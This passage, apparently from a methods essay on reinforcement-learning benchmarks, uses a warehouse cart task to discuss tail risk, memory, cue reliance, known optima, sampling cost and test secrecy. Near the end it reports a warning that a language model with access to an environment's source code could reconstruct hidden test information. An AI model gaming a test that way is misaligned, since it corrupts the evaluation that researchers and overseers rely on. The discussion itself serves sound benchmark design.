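The safe route gives 90 by both measures. An agent that maximises its average should therefore switch to the safe route once wet floors are more common than 1 in 210. An agent that maximises its CVaR over the worst 1 percent should switch once they are more common than 1 in 21,000. Between these two frequencies, only the second agent should take the safe route. A builder can check the task by varying $p$ and seeing whether each agent switches at the right frequency. RiskyGrid, the corridor of gambles described earlier, also contained risks of known size.

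An agent that uses the sign doesn't face this trade-off, because its returns match or beat those of either fixed route at every quantile. To test caution in an agent with a good memory, the builder can make the sign unreliable. Suppose the warehouse staff forget to put it out in one in ten wet episodes. Using the sign then gives an average return of 99.56 but a CVaR of 56, so a cautious agent should take the safe route even when it sees no sign.

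The learning algorithm must also receive the large loss in full. Suppose the cart receives its whole return as one reward at the end, and the software clips rewards to between -1 and 1, as is usual on Atari. The returns of 90 and 100 both become 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the short route even on a dry floor.

Finally, the loss from an accident has to be permanent. If the cart could go on collecting rewards after a skid, a long enough episode would make up for the loss. To test this, the builder can save the state just after an accident and run the best available policy from there. If the policy recovers much of the loss, the task needs a harsher ending.

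### Does remembering the sign make a difference?

The cart task should be memory-improvable. The builder can check this by training the same kind of network twice, once with the condition of the floor shown at the fork and once without. The best possible average return is 99.98 with this information and 95.8 without it. An ordinary test may not reveal this gap, because the returns from always taking the short route have a standard deviation of about 94. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of the average is about 9.4, more than twice the gap. It takes about 2,000 episodes to bring the standard error down to half the gap. If the tester instead makes the floor wet on purpose, the two agents' returns differ by 2,090 points.

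As in the T-maze, the agent must have no way to store the cue except in its memory. Otherwise the cart could keep to the left of the corridor after seeing the sign, and its position at the fork would show which route to take. The builder can check for this by training an agent without memory. If that agent takes the short route on dry floors and the safe route on wet ones, it is getting the cue some other way, and the builder should narrow the corridor or make the cart follow a fixed path.

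Some events are too rare to learn from. The cart encounters about 200 wet floors in 100,000 training episodes. If it encountered only two, its failure would be weak evidence of a poor memory. A useful control is an agent trained with wet floors in half of its episodes. If that agent also fails, the sign may be too hard to see or the corridor too long for its memory.

The builder can lengthen the corridor without changing the best possible return. Tao and colleagues recommend the T-maze as a basic check of new memory methods for a similar reason. Its best discounted return is always $4\gamma^{n+1}$ for a corridor of $n$ squares, so a researcher can see immediately whether a method has solved it.

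### Changing the colour of the sign

After training, the tester paints the sign blue and changes nothing else. An agent that recognises the picture still averages 99.98, with a CVaR of 98. An agent that learned "yellow means wet" now takes the short route in every episode, so its average falls to 95.8 and its CVaR to -320.

The average has dropped by only about 4 percent. A test of 100 ordinary episodes has an 82 percent chance of containing no wet floor, in which case both agents average exactly 100.

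The paint doesn't affect the floor or the routes, so the best possible score is the same as before. The builder still needs to check that the blue sign is recognisable. A few people who have learned the task with the yellow sign could try the blue one. The builder could also train a new agent with blue signs, as Delfosse and colleagues did with their altered *Pong*, to check that the network can detect them.

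An agent might fail this test because any unfamiliar object confuses it. The tester can therefore add a second variation, in which a yellow sign on a dry floor advertises coffee. An agent that relies on colour will take the safe route and lose 10 points.

As with the coin in CoinRun, training did not show the agent which cue mattered. A fairer version would train the agent on signs of several colours and test it on a new colour.

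### Knowing the best possible score

The cart has so few policies that we can list them all. For larger tasks, builders can first choose a policy and its value in every state, and then construct physics and rewards that make this policy the best one. The agent never sees the chosen policy or its values, but the tester can use them to measure how far the agent is from the optimum. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues, 2026), used it to generate families of control tasks with random noise.

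Anyone can check whether the claimed policy really is the best one. In terms of rewards, the quantity to calculate is

$$V(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where $V$ is the claimed value of a state and $s'$ is the next state. It must be zero for the action that the policy chooses and must not be negative for any other action. If the cart saw no sign, the value at the fork is 100. The result is $100 - 100 = 0$ for the short route and $100 - 90 = 10$ for the safe one. If it saw the sign, the value is 90, and the results are 0 for the safe route and 2,090 for the short one. The policy of using the sign passes.

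This check can catch errors. Ouerdane and colleagues examined five versions of a task in which the best action changes abruptly at a boundary. One version failed their condition because a quantity that had to be at least 1.9 was only 1.43, so they don't count its supposed optimum as proven.

SAC had the smallest gap to the optimum in their experiments on this task, but its excess cost was still about as large as the best possible cost. An ordinary results table would only have shown that SAC came first. (The researchers had deliberately kept training short, so SAC might do better with more.)

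Knowing the best return a policy can achieve is more useful than knowing only an upper limit on the score. In the DeepMind version of Hopper, the reward at each of 1,000 steps is at most 1, so no return can exceed 1,000. Voelcker and colleagues report that some recent algorithms reach at most about 500. Without knowing the best achievable return, we can't tell whether 500 is poor or close to optimal.

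The comparison also has to be fair to an agent that can't see everything. Ouerdane's team therefore split an agent's shortfall into two parts. Let $J_{\text{full}}$ be the best average return with the whole state visible, $J_{\text{out}}$ the best average return using only what the agent has observed, and $J(\pi)$ the agent's own average. Then

$$J_{\text{full}} - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\big(J_{\text{out}} - J(\pi)\big)}_{\text{learning gap}} + \underbrace{\big(J_{\text{full}} - J_{\text{out}}\big)}_{\text{information penalty}}$$

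With the unreliable sign, an agent that always takes the short route scores 4.18 points less than one that can see the floor. Of this difference, 3.76 points are a learning gap, which the agent could have closed by using the sign. The other 0.42 points are lost because the sign is sometimes missing. An agent that can't see the floor could avoid that loss only by losing more on dry floors.

These methods find the policy with the best average, which may not have the best CVaR. We can calculate both policies for the cart, but the one with the best CVaR may be much harder to find in a large task.

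Builders should also work out what a trivial policy would score. In the environments built by Pleiss and colleagues, an agent that always chose the middle of each range would be off by 0.25 on average, so the researchers set the reward to zero for an error of that size. In the cart task, always taking the short route earns 96 percent of the best average score, which makes a poor agent look good. Rescaling the scores so that 95.8 becomes 0 and 99.98 becomes 1 would be clearer. The agent that learned the wrong cue would then drop from 1 to 0 when the sign changed colour.

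### Changing one difficulty at a time

A builder can separately adjust how often the floor is wet, how large the penalty for a skid is, how far the cart must travel while relying on memory, and how reliable the sign is. If an agent fails only when the corridor is long, the cause is probably its memory. The two versions of Hopper differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell why algorithms rank differently on them.

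The builder can check that the settings are separate by changing one and recalculating the table of policies. A longer corridor, for instance, should leave every number in the table the same. Agents should also face several difficulties together, because Dulac-Arnold and colleagues found that a combination of mild problems could make an agent fail.

A test environment should also span a range of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues set the levels of their CRAX tasks so that most current methods could make progress on the easiest level, while the hardest would still leave room for improvement.

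### Measuring the tail at a reasonable cost

A tester who controls the floor can use importance sampling by running 100 wet episodes and 100 dry ones. The cart that learned the wrong colour will skid in all the wet episodes, and weighting the results by how often each kind of floor normally occurs brings the estimated accident rate back to the true 1 in 500. An ordinary test would take about 50,000 episodes to produce 100 accidents.

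Snapshot restarts let a tester compare two actions from the same moment, but they can mislead if the task hides information. A snapshot taken at the fork includes the hidden condition of the floor. If the floor is dry, the short route will return 100 in every replay.

Prasad partly addressed this problem by saving up to 16 visits to each group of states that looked the same to the agent, then measuring how much the average return differed between visits. For the cart, there is a 97 percent chance that the floor would be dry on all 16 ordinary visits to the fork, and the short route would then look perfectly safe. The tester should instead sample the floor's condition again at each restart, using its probability given what the agent has seen.

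Each restart also needs fresh random numbers. Copying the random number generator spoiled one of Prasad's early tests, and Prasad noticed only because a game with randomly appearing objects behaved identically every time. A builder can check for this by replaying a moment where chance is known to matter several times. If the returns never vary, the generator has probably been copied.

The tester also needs enough replays to distinguish a real difference between two actions from noise. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of replays, so going from 200 to 2,000 reduces it by a factor of about three.

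Speed determines how much of this testing a researcher can do. In tests by Tomilin's team, CRAX ran at up to a million steps per second, while Safety-Gymnasium reached only 3,000 to 20,000 on the same hardware. Testing 1,000 trained policies for 100,000 episodes each, with 1,000 steps per episode, would take about 58 days at 20,000 steps per second and 28 hours at a million. The team estimated that their own two-week study would have taken close to a year with the older software.

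Some useful tests are cheap even without such hardware. Prasad's experiments included 9.6 million replays and cost less than 9 dollars in total computing time. Most of the games were tiny, though, and nobody can reset a physical robot to exactly the same state thousands of times. Tests of language-model agents can be expensive because a single episode may require running a large model for hours.

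### What should a paper report?

Test results should include the average return, CVaR, several quantiles and, if possible, the full return distribution. A single quantile can miss a rare large loss, as it did for policy B. A cart that always takes the short route has a 1 percent quantile of 100 but a 0.1 percent quantile of -2,000.

Hou and colleagues report return, average cost and the CVaR of cost separately. They made 30 comparisons between their method and others, each on one task. In 13, their method was at least as good on both return and the CVaR of cost, and better on at least one. In the other 17, the method with the better return had the worse CVaR. Picking a winner in those 17 with a combined score would have required someone to decide how much return a safer tail is worth.

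A paper should also state whether its CVaR applies to whole episodes or to each step. Here it covers the worst share of whole episodes, but the theory by Trinh and colleagues applies it at every step. The step-by-step measure can be much more cautious, because the chance that two independent steps both fall in their worst 1 percent is 1 in 10,000.

### Should researchers extend Atari instead?

Castro argues that researchers who introduce a new benchmark to test one ability risk building their own bias into it. Professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, with no learning algorithm in mind. The games differ in difficulty, appearance and how often they give rewards. Reviewers also know them well enough to judge a new result, but might not be able to judge one from an environment where the agent steers balloons in the stratosphere.

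Researchers can also extend Atari without losing these advantages. They can use sticky actions, masked screens and the difficulty modes built into many games. In 2024, Farebrother and Castro added a version that replaces the nine joystick positions with continuous movement. It runs on the same emulator, so researchers can directly compare agents that use the two kinds of control.

The cart task is open to Castro's criticism. Whoever made the sign yellow already suspected that agents would rely on colour, and a researcher could choose an accident rate at which their own method does well. Reporting results over a wide range of settings would make such a choice harder to hide. Having someone other than the method's inventor choose the settings would be better still.

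Extending Atari removes only some of this bias. If the games contain few large losses, somebody has to add them and decide how large they should be. Nobody knows the best policy for most of the games, and changing a game doesn't reveal it.

Atari is much better for testing agents on held-out variations. Simple changes to familiar games have already exposed serious failures, and people can play the changed games for comparison. Castro also recommends tuning a method on one set of games and reporting results on another, which has become less common. The evidence so far supports keeping Atari for testing held-out variations and using purpose-built tasks when a test needs rare losses or a known optimum.

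Castro wants researchers to study why agents behave as they do in each game and to pay less attention to total scores. This proposal would make Atari more useful, but it is also a criticism of how most papers use Atari now.

### Would controlled experiments teach more than a benchmark?

Jordan and colleagues make a more basic criticism of benchmarking in their 2024 paper *Position*. They argue that even a good benchmark shows only which algorithm scored higher, not why, and that ranking algorithms reliably takes a lot of computation. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew smaller samples from these runs to see what an ordinary study would have found.

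They concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on the usual confidence intervals with fewer than 100 seeds. Even with 100, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Influential papers have often used one to five seeds.

A survey of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from a leading 2022 conference recommends more controlled experiments to find out how an algorithm works. Of those papers, 91 percent compared performance on benchmarks and 35 percent included such an experiment.

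Their own example is a small grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. They compared two ways of making an agent explore, giving it a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and starting episodes in places it has rarely visited. They measured each agent's score from the usual start and how far its policy was from the best one across the whole grid. Only the second measurement could show that starting in rarely visited places improved the policy over a larger part of the grid, and that no method came close to the best policy everywhere.

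A good test environment should have a known optimum and let us control where episodes begin, because the experiment depended on both. Painting the cart's sign blue is also a controlled experiment, because it changes one thing and we can predict the result for each kind of agent. So the criticism applies mainly to using environments for rankings. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea still works outside a controlled experiment.

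Testing any claim about a training method still takes many training runs. A tester needs little compute to check whether one trained cart relies on colour. But if a method produces such a cart in one training run out of ten, a study with ten seeds has a 35 percent chance of missing the problem. In the CRAX experiments, the uncertainty in the final score fell from about 90 percent of the average with two seeds to 22 percent with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 percent with 20 seeds.

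### Are invented risks realistic?

A builder can add rare bad outcomes to almost any task by introducing random losses, but these may have little to do with real danger. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) modifies several tasks to make the cautious policy easy to identify, and describes designing practically relevant tasks as a research problem in its own right.

Adding hazards doesn't always create a trade-off between average return and the worst outcomes. *RAMAC* (2025) added random hazards to MuJoCo tasks and trained agents from recorded data. On one HalfCheetah dataset, changing how much of the lower tail the agent tried to improve clearly changed its CVaR but hardly affected its average return. On a Walker2d dataset, the more cautious settings improved both, probably because disasters were so common that avoiding them raised the average too. A builder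 therefore has to check whether there is a trade-off after adding the hazards.

An invented risk can show whether an agent responds sensibly to danger, but not how often it would cause an accident once deployed. Estimating that rate requires probabilities drawn from real records, as in the simulated traffic of Feng and colleagues. Ouerdane and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a strong result on their own tasks doesn't show that an agent is ready for deployment.

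### Can a test stay useful once it is public?

Developers who know that the sign will change colour can train their agents on signs of every colour. This would make the agents better at reading signs, but the test would no longer show whether they rely on other accidental cues.

Ouerdane and colleagues recommend keeping the final test's random seeds and some of its settings private. The software must also never pass the hidden state to the agent, even in diagnostic messages. They warn that a language model with access to an environment's source code could work out how to reconstruct the hidden information.

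Private seeds prevent an agent from memorising particular episodes, but developers can still train it for a known type of change. The people who run the test would have to keep inventing new types, such as moving the sign or replacing the picture with words. Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the test, and deprives them of the familiarity that Castro values in Atari. One compromise is to publish each set of variations after using it and replace it with a new one.
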